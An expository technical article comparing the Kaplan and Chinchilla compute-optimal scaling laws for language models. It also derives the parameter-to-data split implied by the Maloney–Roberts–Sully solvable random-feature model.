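# Compute-optimal scaling in the Maloney–Roberts–Sully model, compared with Kaplan and Chinchilla

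## What Kaplan and Chinchilla measured about splitting a compute budget

Neural scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Developers use them to plan large language models because they can usually afford to train such a model only once. A developer with a given number of processors for a given number of weeks can perform a fixed number of arithmetic operations, and can use them to train a larger network or to train a smaller one on more text. Compute-optimal scaling is the study of which split gives the lowest error and how that split should change as the compute budget grows.

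Two sets of experiments disagreed about how to split a growing compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that most of it should go into larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that model and data should grow together. Their result is usually called Chinchilla, after the model they trained to test it. In the same year, the physicists Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully published a far simpler learning system whose error they could calculate rather than measure, and its best split agrees with Chinchilla's. How much that agreement tells us depends partly on what the experiments established.

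N is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The error is the loss, an average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that comes next. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, takes about two operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so one pass over the data takes C ≈ 6ND operations in total. With C fixed, doubling the model's size halves the text it can train on. The loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a tiny network soon runs out of capacity however much text it trains on, and an enormous one reaches the compute limit after too little text.

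Loss falls roughly as N^(−α_N) when data are plentiful, and as D^(−α_D) when the model is large enough. These are power laws, so each tenfold increase in N or D divides the loss by roughly the same factor under those conditions. If either quantity is too small, adding more of the other barely reduces the loss. The best model size also tends to follow a power law, N ∝ C^p, where p is the allocation exponent. Since C is proportional to ND, the best D grows as C^(1−p). For a budget a hundred times larger, p = 0.5 calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the data, while p = 0.73 calls for 29 times the parameters and only 3.5 times the data.

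### Kaplan's two answers

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. For the case where size and data both limit the result, they fitted a single formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

The fit gave α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103. N_c and D_c are constants that depend on how the text is split into tokens. With unlimited data the formula reduces to a power law in N, and with an unlimited model it reduces to a power law in D. Kaplan and colleagues chose this form partly because they expected overfitting, the extra loss from learning accidents of a limited dataset, to shrink as 1/D when D is large. They called that argument speculative and relied on the quality of the fit, which was excellent except for the smallest dataset. The formula implies that overfitting depends on the ratio N^0.74/D,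 where 0.74 is α_N/α_D, so a model eight times larger needs only about five times the data to avoid a penalty. The solvable model of Maloney, Roberts and Sully reproduces a version of the same formula.

The formula also contains a compute split, though Kaplan and colleagues did not use it for that. Put D = C/(6N) into the bracket. The first term, (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D), falls as the model grows, and the second becomes 6·D_c·N/C, which rises. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives N^(1+α_N/α_D) ∝ C, and so

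p = α_D/(α_N + α_D) = 0.103/0.179 ≈ 0.58.

Along this path D grows as N^0.74, the same rule as for overfitting. However, the fit used losses from runs that continued until the test loss stopped improving, with repeated passes over the smaller datasets. The formula does not include the number of training steps, and setting C = 6ND assumes that a single pass would have reached the same loss.

The paper's best-known exponent, 0.73, comes from a separate analysis in which data were effectively unlimited but training steps were limited. The fitted formula was L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (S_c/S)^(α_S), with S the number of parameter updates, α_N = 0.077 and α_S = 0.76. Loss falls about ten times as steeply with steps as with size, so additional steps soon bring little improvement. Kaplan and colleagues combined this formula with an estimate of the most efficient batch size (the number of tokens per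 update), which grows as the loss falls, and predicted p ≈ 0.71. They also measured directly which model size did best at each level of compute and got 0.73, after correcting for having trained every model at the same batch size. On this account, the number of steps should grow only as C^0.03, and nearly all the extra data should go into larger batches.

Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws contradict each other at large compute budgets. Avoiding overfitting requires data to grow as N^0.74, which is C^0.54 when p = 0.73, but compute-optimal training with the same p uses data that grows only as about C^0.26. With a large enough budget, the predicted loss falls below what so little data could support. They noticed this and estimated that it happens near 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They concluded that their laws must fail at or before that point, and conjectured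 that it might mark where a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text. A more likely explanation now is that their measured value of p was too high.

### Chinchilla's three estimates

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated p in three ways.

One was to trace the envelope of the training curves. They trained each model size for four different run lengths, went through 1,500 levels of compute, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each. This gave p = 0.50. They also drew equal-compute curves, often called IsoFLOP profiles: for each of nine budgets they trained a range of model sizes, adjusting the tokens so that every run cost the same, and fitted a parabola to the losses. The lowest points of the nine parabolas gave p = 0.49. Finally they fitted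 a formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D)

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α_N = 0.34 and α_D = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can fully predict text. The other terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite training. The powers look nothing like Kaplan's 0.076 and 0.103, in part because they describe only the loss above E, whereas Kaplan's formula has no floor.

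Only the ratio of the two powers matters for the split. At the best point, moving a little compute from data to parameters leaves the loss unchanged, which requires α_N·A/N^(α_N) = α_D·B/D^(α_D). N^(α_N) and D^(α_D) therefore grow in proportion, as they do in Kaplan's joint formula, and p is again α_D/(α_N + α_D), which is 0.46 here.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their estimates at the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They estimated that the best model for that budget had 40 to 70 billion parameters, and they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of the Pile, a collection of text datasets, and scored 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. This is strong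 evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but weaker evidence about p, because one pair of models at one budget cannot determine a slope, and Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer.

Of the three estimates, 0.46 differed most from the others, largely because of a fitting error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data of about 240 runs from the coordinates and colours of a published figure and refitted the formula. They got α_N = 0.348 and α_D = 0.366, nearly equal, and p = 0.513 with a standard error of about 0.02. The original interval for p, 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow; they estimated that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 runs. A lead author on the Chinchilla paper then confirmed that the team had averaged the errors over runs instead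 of summing them, and that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the data exponent to 0.28 in print introduced further error. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the refitted ones imply about 20, in line with the other two methods and with how the team trained Chinchilla.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the two results to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Training usually begins with a warmup, during which the rate climbs from near zero, and then lowers the rate gradually until the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run, stretched over about 130 billion tokens, and recorded the losses along the way. At 10 billion tokens on that schedule, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than that of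 a run designed to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues never showed that this changes p, however, and two later studies found that it hardly does.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the gap to how parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trend with model size looked cleaner without them. This omission is trivial only in large models, because for networks of a constant shape the embedding table grows in proportion to the width, while the rest of the network grows with the cube of the width. Pearce and Song wrote the total as N_total = N + ωN^(1/3), where N is the count without embeddings, and fitted ω ≈ 47,500 to Chinchilla's model list. With that value, embeddings make up half of all parameters when N is about ten million, which is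 well inside the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied.

They next assumed that Chinchilla's loss formula was correct, rewrote it in terms of non-embedding parameters and compute, and generated artificial training curves for 20 models spanning Kaplan's sizes. On those curves, the best model size grew with an exponent of p = 0.74 using the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 using those of Besiroglu and colleagues. Without embeddings, the true relationship is curved, and a straight line fitted to its lower end is too steep. As a check, they trained five very small models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and found p = 0.49 when counting all parameters and 0.74 when excluding embeddings. Using several learning-rate schedules per model instead of one raised p from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted a decrease.

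Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, did the more laborious thing and reproduced Kaplan's result with over 900 training runs, then removed its suspected faults one at a time. They aimed at 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues had before their batch-size correction. The faults were:

- Kaplan's compute count omitted the last layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The omission understates the cost by roughly 10% for the larger models in the study and 90% for the smallest.
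- The warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models had to train for longer than was otherwise optimal just to get past it, which made the best D grow too slowly with compute.
- A single batch size of about half a million tokens left small models with only a few hundred updates.

The table shows p after each correction, with earlier corrections kept, on two collections of web text.

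| Setting | p, OpenWebText2 | p, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup scaled to model size | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to run length | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

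Matching the learning-rate decay to the run length, as Hoffmann proposed, changes p by only 0.03. The runs in the final row use no decay, and their p still matches the Chinchilla value. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored the old count and the long warmup, they got 0.717, close to Kaplan's published 0.73.

Both explanations make the parameter count the largest single factor, but they differ on whether it is nearly sufficient. Porian and colleagues have the better evidence, because their runs used roughly as much compute as Kaplan's, about a thousand times as much as Pearce and Song's, and only they examined the warmup. They tuned their settings for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which might favour the Chinchilla answer, but their own analysis of the tuning data suggests that the effect is small. The faults in Kaplan's analysis all fade as models grow, because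 the last layer becomes negligible, a fixed warmup becomes short by comparison and tuning matters less. Kaplan's exponent described small models under particular settings, and it was a mistake to extend it to large ones.

### Where the estimate stands

Later work has mostly confirmed a value near one half, though estimates differ in the second decimal. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15% from those given by the standard formula for the listed architectures. Refitting with each of three versions of the counts still gave a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. When they deliberately distorted the counts, multiplying every count by a constant shifted the ratio but did not make it drift with compute. Adding or subtracting a constant did make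 it drift, and leaving out embeddings is roughly that kind of error.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists published exponents for ordinary transformers on web text. They are 0.458 from the OLMo project, 0.575 from the transformer baseline in a study of a rival architecture, and 0.450, 0.524 or 0.578 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, depending on the dataset. DeepSeek attributed its highest value to cleaner data. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of it.

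Some of the spread comes from the equal-compute method itself, which is the main focus of Czech and colleagues' criticism. The method fits a parabola to the loss curve at constant compute, but the curve is not a true parabola. If the tested model sizes drift away from the optimum as budgets rise, the fitted exponent shifts too. For Meta's Llama 3, the method gives a data exponent of 0.537, so p = 0.463. It overstates the best number of tokens at the full training budget by about 60% compared with a direct fit of the additive formula to the same runs. Direct fits can also disagree with each other. Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to Chinchilla runs below 10^21 operations and got 0.557 to 0.567, well above Besiroglu's 0.513.

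Curvature may be part of the reason. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size fell below a power law at their highest budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating that size. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports the same bend in a family of Romanian language models, and an exponent below 0.5. If the bend is real, p depends on the range of budgets, and a fit to small budgets alone will give a higher value.

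An exponent of p = 0.5 means that the best ratio of data to parameters stays constant as compute grows. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports a constant ratio for most of its configurations, measuring data in bytes, and the pattern is clearest above 10^20 operations. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refitted the Chinchilla runs with exponents fixed at values that imply p = 0.5, but found a best ratio of about 36 tokens per parameter instead of 20. The form of the law is also unsettled, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a form that combines Kaplan's coupling of N and D with Chinchilla's exponents.

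Some measurements still give higher values of p. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports 0.56 and 0.60 from two fitting methods. It counts all parameters, but it studies networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses and covers only four small budgets. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys earlier measurements and notes that fitting choices alone can move the exponent anywhere from 0.46 to 0.80.

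For ordinary transformers trained on text, with all parameters counted and the settings tuned, p seems to lie between about 0.45 and 0.58. This range excludes 0.73 but includes the 0.58 implied by Kaplan's own joint formula. It is still wide for planning far ahead. With a thousand times the budget, the best model size is 24 times larger if p = 0.46 and 51 times larger if p = 0.57.

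## How the Maloney–Roberts–Sully model produces a scaling law

The language-model experiments show that loss falls roughly as a power law, but they don't explain why. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Maloney, Roberts and Sully investigated which properties of a dataset and a model lead to a scaling law, and when the law should fail.

### Power laws in real data

If each example in a dataset is a list of numbers, the covariance matrix records how every pair of those numbers varies together. Its eigenvectors are uncorrelated directions in which the data vary, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Sometimes it has a gap between a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones, and an analyst can keep the large ones and discard the rest as noise.

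Maloney and colleagues found no such gap in two natural datasets, CIFAR-10 and WikiText. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. WikiText is a set of Wikipedia articles, which they turned into lists of 768 numbers using the embedding table of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. From about the tenth eigenvalue onwards, both spectra fall roughly as i^−(1+α), where i is the eigenvalue's rank and α, the spectral exponent, is positive. Each direction matters slightly less than the one before, with no natural cutoff, so a learner that captures more directions keeps improving, but by less each time.

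The power law in the eigenvalues ends at the number of examples or the number of inputs, whichever is smaller. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 inputs, so the inputs set the limit. To test whether the remaining 47,000 images could still be useful, Maloney, Roberts and Sully passed 15,000 of the images through two random maps into larger spaces. The first map was linear and added only zero eigenvalues, because weighted sums of the original inputs contain no new directions. The second applied a ReLU to each sum, which replaces negative values with zero. The power law then grew longer as they added features, until its length reached the number of images. With a nonlinear map, the smaller of N and D therefore determines how many useful directions are available.

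### Building the model

Nonlinear maps such as the ReLU are hard to analyse, so Maloney and colleagues used linear features instead. A neural network expands a small input into many features, whereas their model starts from a very large set of M hidden components and takes a smaller number of features from it. As long as M exceeds both N and D, the spectrum of the features still follows a power law that ends at the smaller of N and D.

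1. **Data.** Each example consists of M latent components x_1, …, x_M, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The variance of the i-th component is λ_i = λ_1·i^−(1+α).
2. **Labels.** The quantity to predict is y = w_1x_1 + … + w_Mx_M, with random weights w_i of the same typical size.
3. **Features.** The learner has no direct access to the latent components. It receives N features, each a random weighted sum of all M components, and these weights never change.
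4. **Training.** The prediction is a weighted sum of the N features. Ridge regression chooses the N weights θ_j that minimise ½Σ(prediction − label)² + ½γΣθ_j² over D training examples. The ridge parameter γ sets the penalty on large weights.

The N weights θ_j are the only trainable parameters. A standard formula gives their best values directly, so the model has no learning rate or training steps. Its loss is therefore the loss that training would reach with unlimited compute.

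Simpler versions of the model do not work. If all the latent components have equal variance, the loss does not follow a power law. If the learner uses the latent components themselves as features, enlarging the learner also adds components to the labels, which makes the task harder. The labels also need to depend on all M components, so that fewer than M features are never enough. Maloney and colleagues considered this necessary to imitate next-token prediction, a reasonable guess about language that they did not test.

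### The loss without a penalty

The test loss depends on several random matrices and must be averaged over them. Maloney and colleagues expanded the loss as an infinite series and kept track of the terms with Feynman diagrams, a notation from particle physics. When N and D are large, only the diagrams that can be drawn without crossing lines matter, and these can be summed exactly. In simulations, the resulting formula fails noticeably only when N or D is about ten or less.

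In the ridgeless limit, where γ goes to zero, the result for N < D < M is

L = (σ²/2M) · Δ(N) / (1 − N/D)

and for D < N < M it is the mirror image,

L = (σ²/2M) · Δ(D) / (1 − D/N).

Here σ² sets the size of the label weights, and Δ(n) is the solution of

Σ λ_i / (Δ + nλ_i) = 1,

with the sum running over all M components. Δ(N) is the part of the data's variance that N random features miss even with unlimited data, and Δ(D) is the part that D samples miss even with unlimited features.

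The power law follows from the equation for Δ. Multiplying both sides by n makes the terms nλ_i/(Δ + nλ_i) add up to n. A term is close to one if λ_i is much larger than Δ/n, and close to zero if λ_i is much smaller. For the total to be n, the terms have to drop from one to zero at roughly the n-th component, so Δ/n is about as large as λ_n. Since λ_n falls as n^−(1+α), Δ falls as n^−α. The loss exponent is one less than the exponent of the spectrum because the loss adds up all the variance beyond the cutoff. Random features miss more variance than the best possible N directions would, by a factor of π²/4 ≈ 2.5 in the full solution for α = 1 and a very large M. This affects the constant but not the exponent.

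The other factor, 1/(1 − N/D), measures overfitting. The labels contain no noise, but they depend partly on directions that the features miss, and this part acts like noise in the fit. With far more samples than features, the noise averages out. As N approaches D, the learner has just enough weights to fit every training point, including the noise, and its weights become very large. The factor is 2 at N = D/2 and 10 at N = 0.9D, and it diverges at N = D. Beyond that point, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, ridge regression with a vanishing penalty selects the smallest, and the loss falls again. This pattern is called double descent.

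Swapping N and D turns one formula into the other. Each feature and each sample is a random probe of the latent space, and whichever is scarcer limits the learner. The calculation shows that this symmetry is exact when the labels are noiseless, even though the samples follow the power law and the feature weights don't. Because of the symmetry, the loss falls with the same exponent α in model size and in data.

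### The loss with the best penalty

Nobody would train a model at the point where its loss diverges, and a suitable penalty removes the divergence. For each N and D, Maloney and colleagues searched numerically for the ridge parameter with the lowest test loss. The results lay close to

L = L_0 (1/N + 1/D)^α,

which is Kaplan's joint formula with equal exponents for size and data. They did not derive this. They fitted it to simulations, chiefly with M = 6,000 and α = 1, and said that they could not optimise the ridge parameter analytically. The fit had little freedom, however. The ridgeless solution supplies the constant L_0 and the behaviour when N and D are very different, so only the region in between was a guess.

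The table compares the two cases for D = 1,000, α = 1 and a very large M. It gives each loss as a multiple of the loss that a model with unlimited features would reach on the same data.

| Features N | Loss without a penalty | Loss with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 900 | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 2.0 |
| 1,100 | 11.0 | 1.9 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
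| 10,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With the penalty, the loss follows a power law while features are scarce, then levels off once data are the bottleneck, as in language models.

The formula needs another correction when N or D approaches M. Subtracting 1/M^α to give L_0[(1/N + 1/D)^α − 1/M^α] restores the fit. If N exceeds M, the loss drops to zero as D reaches M, because nothing remains to learn. With noisy labels, the loss falls as 1/D instead. Maloney and colleagues saw no sign of such a change in language models and suggested using the corrected formula to estimate M for text.

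Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, solved the same model for every value of the ridge parameter. The solution reproduces the ridgeless result and shows that the symmetry between N and D holds at every value. Setting the parameter too high always hurts performance, but setting it too low does little harm unless N and D are close.

The fitted formula still holds approximately. Zhang found that the best achievable loss is (1/N + 1/D)^α multiplied by a constant and a correction factor. This factor equals one when α = 1, the value in the main simulations, which helps explain why the fit looked so good. It also approaches one when N and D are very different. Otherwise it can differ substantially from one. At N = D, Zhang's expression gives about 0.72 for α = 2 and 1.09 for α = 0.5. But the factor depends on N and D only through their ratio, so if both grow in proportion,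 it stays constant and the loss still falls with the power α.

Zhang's solution also explains the sum 1/N + 1/D. At α = 1, the best penalty leaves the learner with an effective number of latent components equal to ND/(N + D), the reciprocal of this sum. With a thousand features and a thousand samples, that is 500, whereas the unpenalised fit uses all thousand and overfits without limit. However, Zhang replaced a sum over components with an integral, which is accurate unless α is much smaller than one. The approximation may therefore be inaccurate for Kaplan's exponents, which are around 0.1, if they are read as values of α.

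### How far the model resembles a neural network

The latent components substitute for what a nonlinear network does to its inputs. To test how well they do this, Maloney and colleagues used their model to generate artificial examples with 784 inputs each, as in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They put both kinds of data through a random ReLU layer with 20,000 features and trained a linear model on top. For MNIST, the task was to tell sevens from nines. The loss on the artificial data stopped improving once the number of samples passed 784, while the loss on MNIST kept falling as a power law up to the largest training set they tried, about 12,000 images.

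The ReLU lengthened the power law in the spectrum in both cases, but a long power law is not sufficient unless the new directions also help to predict the labels. In the artificial data, reducing the latent components to 784 inputs destroyed information that the labels depend on, and no later processing could recover it. Real images apparently retain nearly all the information that matters in their pixels. The model reproduces the effect of a nonlinear network on the loss, but it doesn't explain how the network finds useful features in a limited input.

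Later work has paid more attention to the labels. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) predicts how loss falls with sample size in kernel regression, a close relative of random-feature regression, on real image datasets including ImageNet. The predictions require both the data's covariance matrix and a breakdown of the target into polynomials of the inputs. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) adapts the Maloney–Roberts–Sully framework to ReLU features and gives the target its own power law. The loss exponent then depends on both power laws, whereas in the original model it depends only on α.

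*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) partly proves that the spectrum lengthens. For Gaussian data passed through random weights and then a polynomial, it proves that the feature eigenvalues have the same power-law exponent as those of the inputs, apart from logarithmic factors, and that the power law can extend well past the number of inputs. With a polynomial of degree p, it can extend across nearly v^p features built from v inputs. The theorem does not cover ReLU, but the paper's experiments with ReLU suggest the same result.

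The logarithmic factors can noticeably flatten the spectrum. Paquette and colleagues applied quadratic and cubic functions to inputs whose eigenvalues fall as i^−1.31, and measured slopes between 1.06 and 1.17 over eigenvalues 11 to 200. In the Maloney–Roberts–Sully model the loss exponent is the slope minus one, so this would reduce it from 0.31 to between 0.06 and 0.17. The original exponent should return at high enough ranks, but these may be far beyond any practical model. Maloney and colleagues had also noticed a slight flattening after their ReLU layer, and pointed out that it would make the loss fall more slowly.

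The model's largest difference from a real network is that its features never change. An infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent does behave like a linear model with one fixed feature per parameter, which is also why Maloney and colleagues could treat the number of features as a model size. But networks of practical width learn their features from data. Because the model produces a scaling law with fixed features, Maloney and colleagues suggested that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws. That is a fair conclusion about whether a power law appears, but the result is little evidence about the exponent. They thought that adding feature learning would break the symmetry between N and D, and might produce unequal exponents like Kaplan's.

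Experiments by Paquette and colleagues give some reason to expect the exponent to change. The spectrum of the raw CIFAR-10 images had a slope of 1.35. Layers with random weights mostly flattened the spectrum, but after training, the last layer's spectrum was steeper than that of the raw images, with a slope of 1.40 to 1.53 in the three networks they tried.

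## The split the model implies, set against the two empirical laws

Maloney and colleagues concluded from their loss formula that model size N should grow in proportion to training set size D, a rule they call equiparameterization. This is because each additional sample lets the learner pick out roughly one more direction in the latent space, the next in the data's power-law spectrum, and the learner needs one more feature to represent it. The rule assumes a well-chosen penalty, since without one N = D is the worst possible choice.

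Maloney and colleagues reached this rule by asking how to avoid a bottleneck, which is a slightly different question from how to spend a budget. They compared the loss curves of two learners, one with eight times as much data as the other. As features are added, the loss of the learner with more data levels off later and at a lower value, so growing N and D together keeps the loss falling. They argued that practical deep learning belongs near N = D, rather than in the regime many theorists study, where N is much larger than D. They also cited a list of influential machine-learning systems from 1952 to 2021, in which parameter counts rise almost exactly in proportion to training-set sizes, though the practitioners who built those systems may not have made the best choice.

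Maloney and colleagues described their rule as consistent with Chinchilla and slightly counter to Kaplan's first results, with two qualifications. A linear model's best split may not carry over to networks that learn their features. The exact solution also assumes unlimited compute, so the model can describe a trade-off between parameters and data but not Kaplan's compute-limited laws. This second qualification affects the comparison considerably, because Kaplan's p = 0.73 comes from an analysis of training steps, which the model doesn't have. Kaplan's joint formula in N and D is a fairer comparison, and the p ≈ 0.58 it implies is much closer to the model's rule.

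### Adding a budget

The paper contains no compute budget, but its formula makes it easy to add one. Suppose that the budget fixes the product ND at some value K, in imitation of C ≈ 6ND. With the best penalty the loss is L_0(1/N + 1/D)^α, and

1/N + 1/D = (N + D)/(ND) = (N + D)/K.

The best split therefore minimizes the sum N + D for a given product K, which gives N = D = √K. The loss there is L_0·2^α·K^(−α/2), and p = 0.5.

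For K = 10^6 and α = 1, the best split is 1,000 features and 1,000 samples, which gives a loss of 0.002·L_0. Using 500 features and 2,000 samples raises the loss by 25%, and using 100 features and 10,000 samples makes it five times as high. With a budget 100 times larger, the best split has ten times as many features and samples, and the loss is one-tenth as high.

Without a penalty, the best N and D still grow in proportion. For N < D and a very large M, the ridgeless loss at fixed K is proportional to N^(−α)/(1 − N²/K), which is smallest when N/D = α/(2 + α). Because the loss is symmetric in N and D, the inverse ratio is equally good. In the example, the two solutions are 577 features with 1,732 samples and 1,732 features with 577 samples. Both have a loss 30% higher than the penalised learner's at N = D.

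Proportional growth doesn't depend on the formula for compute either. If the compute budget fixes N^a·D^b instead of ND, the best D/N is a/b. For example, solving the regression exactly requires computing the covariance matrix of the features, which takes about N²D operations, so the best split would be two samples per feature at every budget. With Kaplan's joint formula, the same calculation gives D ∝ N^(α_N/α_D) for any a and b. The compute formula therefore affects the constant, while the loss exponents α_N and α_D determine how fast D must grow relative to N. D grows in proportion to N when those exponents are equal, as they are in the model. Zhang's correction to the loss formula doesn't change this.

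Label noise does change the split. Without a penalty, independent random errors in the labels add (σ_ε²/2)·N/(D − N) to the loss when N < D, where σ_ε² is the variance of the errors. This term depends only on the ratio of N to D, so it stays constant if they grow in proportion, and eventually D has to grow faster than N. Minimising the total loss at fixed ND then gives N ∝ K^(1/(2+α)) for large budgets. The exponent p is 0.33 for α = 1, a clear departure from equiparameterization. For α = 0.1, which is closer to Kaplan's exponents, p is 0.48, which no existing experiment could distinguish from 0.5. Maloney and colleagues were unsure whether independent noise is an appropriate assumption for next-token prediction.

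### One template for the three laws

A formula proposed in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, includes all three laws as special cases:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^u + B/D^v)^q

Chinchilla's law has q = 1, so the two penalties add. Kaplan's has E = 0, v = 1 and q = α_D. The solvable model has E = 0, u = v = 1, A = B and q = α. For any E and q, the loss at fixed ND is lowest where the bracket is smallest, so p = v/(u + v).

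| Law | u | v | q | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's joint formula | 0.74 | 1 | 0.103 | 0.58 |
| Chinchilla, refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Solvable model, best penalty | 1 | 1 | α | 0.50 |
| *Skaling*, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| *Skaling*, SK-Grid runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The solvable model therefore has Kaplan's form but Chinchilla's allocation exponent. The two are compatible because the outer power q determines how a shortage of parameters and a shortage of data combine, but does not affect the split. Suppose each shortage alone would leave an excess loss of 1. If q = 1, the two together leave 2. If q = 0.2, they leave only 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15, so fixing just one of them lowers the loss by only about 0.15. At α = 1, the value in most of Maloney and colleagues' simulations, the outer power is 1 and the solvable model is additive.

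The model's best ratio is one sample per feature, not Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Maloney and colleagues claimed only that the ratio should stay constant as models grow. Their ratio is one because A = B, which follows from the exact symmetry between features and noiseless samples. Language models need not have A = B. In an additive law with both exponents at 0.35, the best D/N is (B/A)^(1/0.35), so B needs to be only about three times A to give a ratio of 20. It is also unclear why one token should count as one sample. The ratio matters less when the exponents are small. At α = 0.1, choosing D = 20N instead of D = N in the solvable model raises the loss by only 9%.

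### Do size and data interact in real training runs?

Under an additive law, an extra billion parameters reduces the loss by the same amount however much data the model has. In the solvable model it generally doesn't. The mixed derivative, which measures how the effect of more parameters changes as data grow, is

∂²L/∂N∂D = L_0·α(α − 1)·(1/N + 1/D)^(α−2)/(N²D²).

This is negative when α < 1, so each resource becomes more valuable as the other grows. Measured exponents for language models are all below one, so a linear model with similar exponents should show this interaction.

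*Skaling* tests for it on two sets of language-model runs that vary model size and the amount of data separately. The Farseer set, from earlier work, has 404 runs, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters trained on 1 to 512 billion tokens. The Meta team produced the other set, SK-Grid, by training models of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters on 0.3 to 316 billion tokens. SK-Grid has 134 runs according to the main text and 125 according to the appendix.

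The team first estimated the derivatives of the loss without assuming any scaling law, by fitting small polynomials to groups of neighbouring runs. The mixed derivative was nonzero throughout the grid, mostly negative, and shrank roughly as N^(−1.1)·D^(−1.1). In the solvable model it shrinks as N^(−(2+α)) when N and D grow together, so the two would match if α ≈ 0.2, which lies between Kaplan's exponents and Chinchilla's.

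They then fitted the additive and coupled formulas to part of each dataset and predicted the losses of runs with larger models or more data. The table shows the average percentage errors, together with results for models trained on code and for Chinchilla's own runs.

| Dataset | Fitted q | Larger models: additive, coupled | More data: additive, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | 0.41 | 1.48, 0.47 | 1.98, 0.88 |
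| SK-Grid | 0.31 | 0.83, 0.39 | 1.44, 0.58 |
| Farseer, code | 0.77 | 0.93, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.26 |
| Chinchilla | 0.77 | 1.16, 1.28 | 0.63, 0.51 |

The additive formula was inaccurate mainly where model size and data were badly out of balance, but not only there. In a separate test, the team held out the 112 Farseer runs that used the most compute, which covered 14 ratios of tokens to parameters. For ratios of 10 to 40, which matter most for compute-optimal training, the average error was 3.47% for the additive formula and 0.88% for the coupled formula.

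On Chinchilla's data, however, the coupling is weak and brings little benefit. The Meta team suspects that training settings explain part of the difference, since badly tuned runs can hide an interaction. The fitted values of q are also less certain than they look, because a lower q can offset a lower floor E. On Farseer, allowing q to vary cut E from 0.45 to 0.03, and no run was large enough to show where the floor is. The mixed derivative is better evidence, since a constant floor doesn't affect it.

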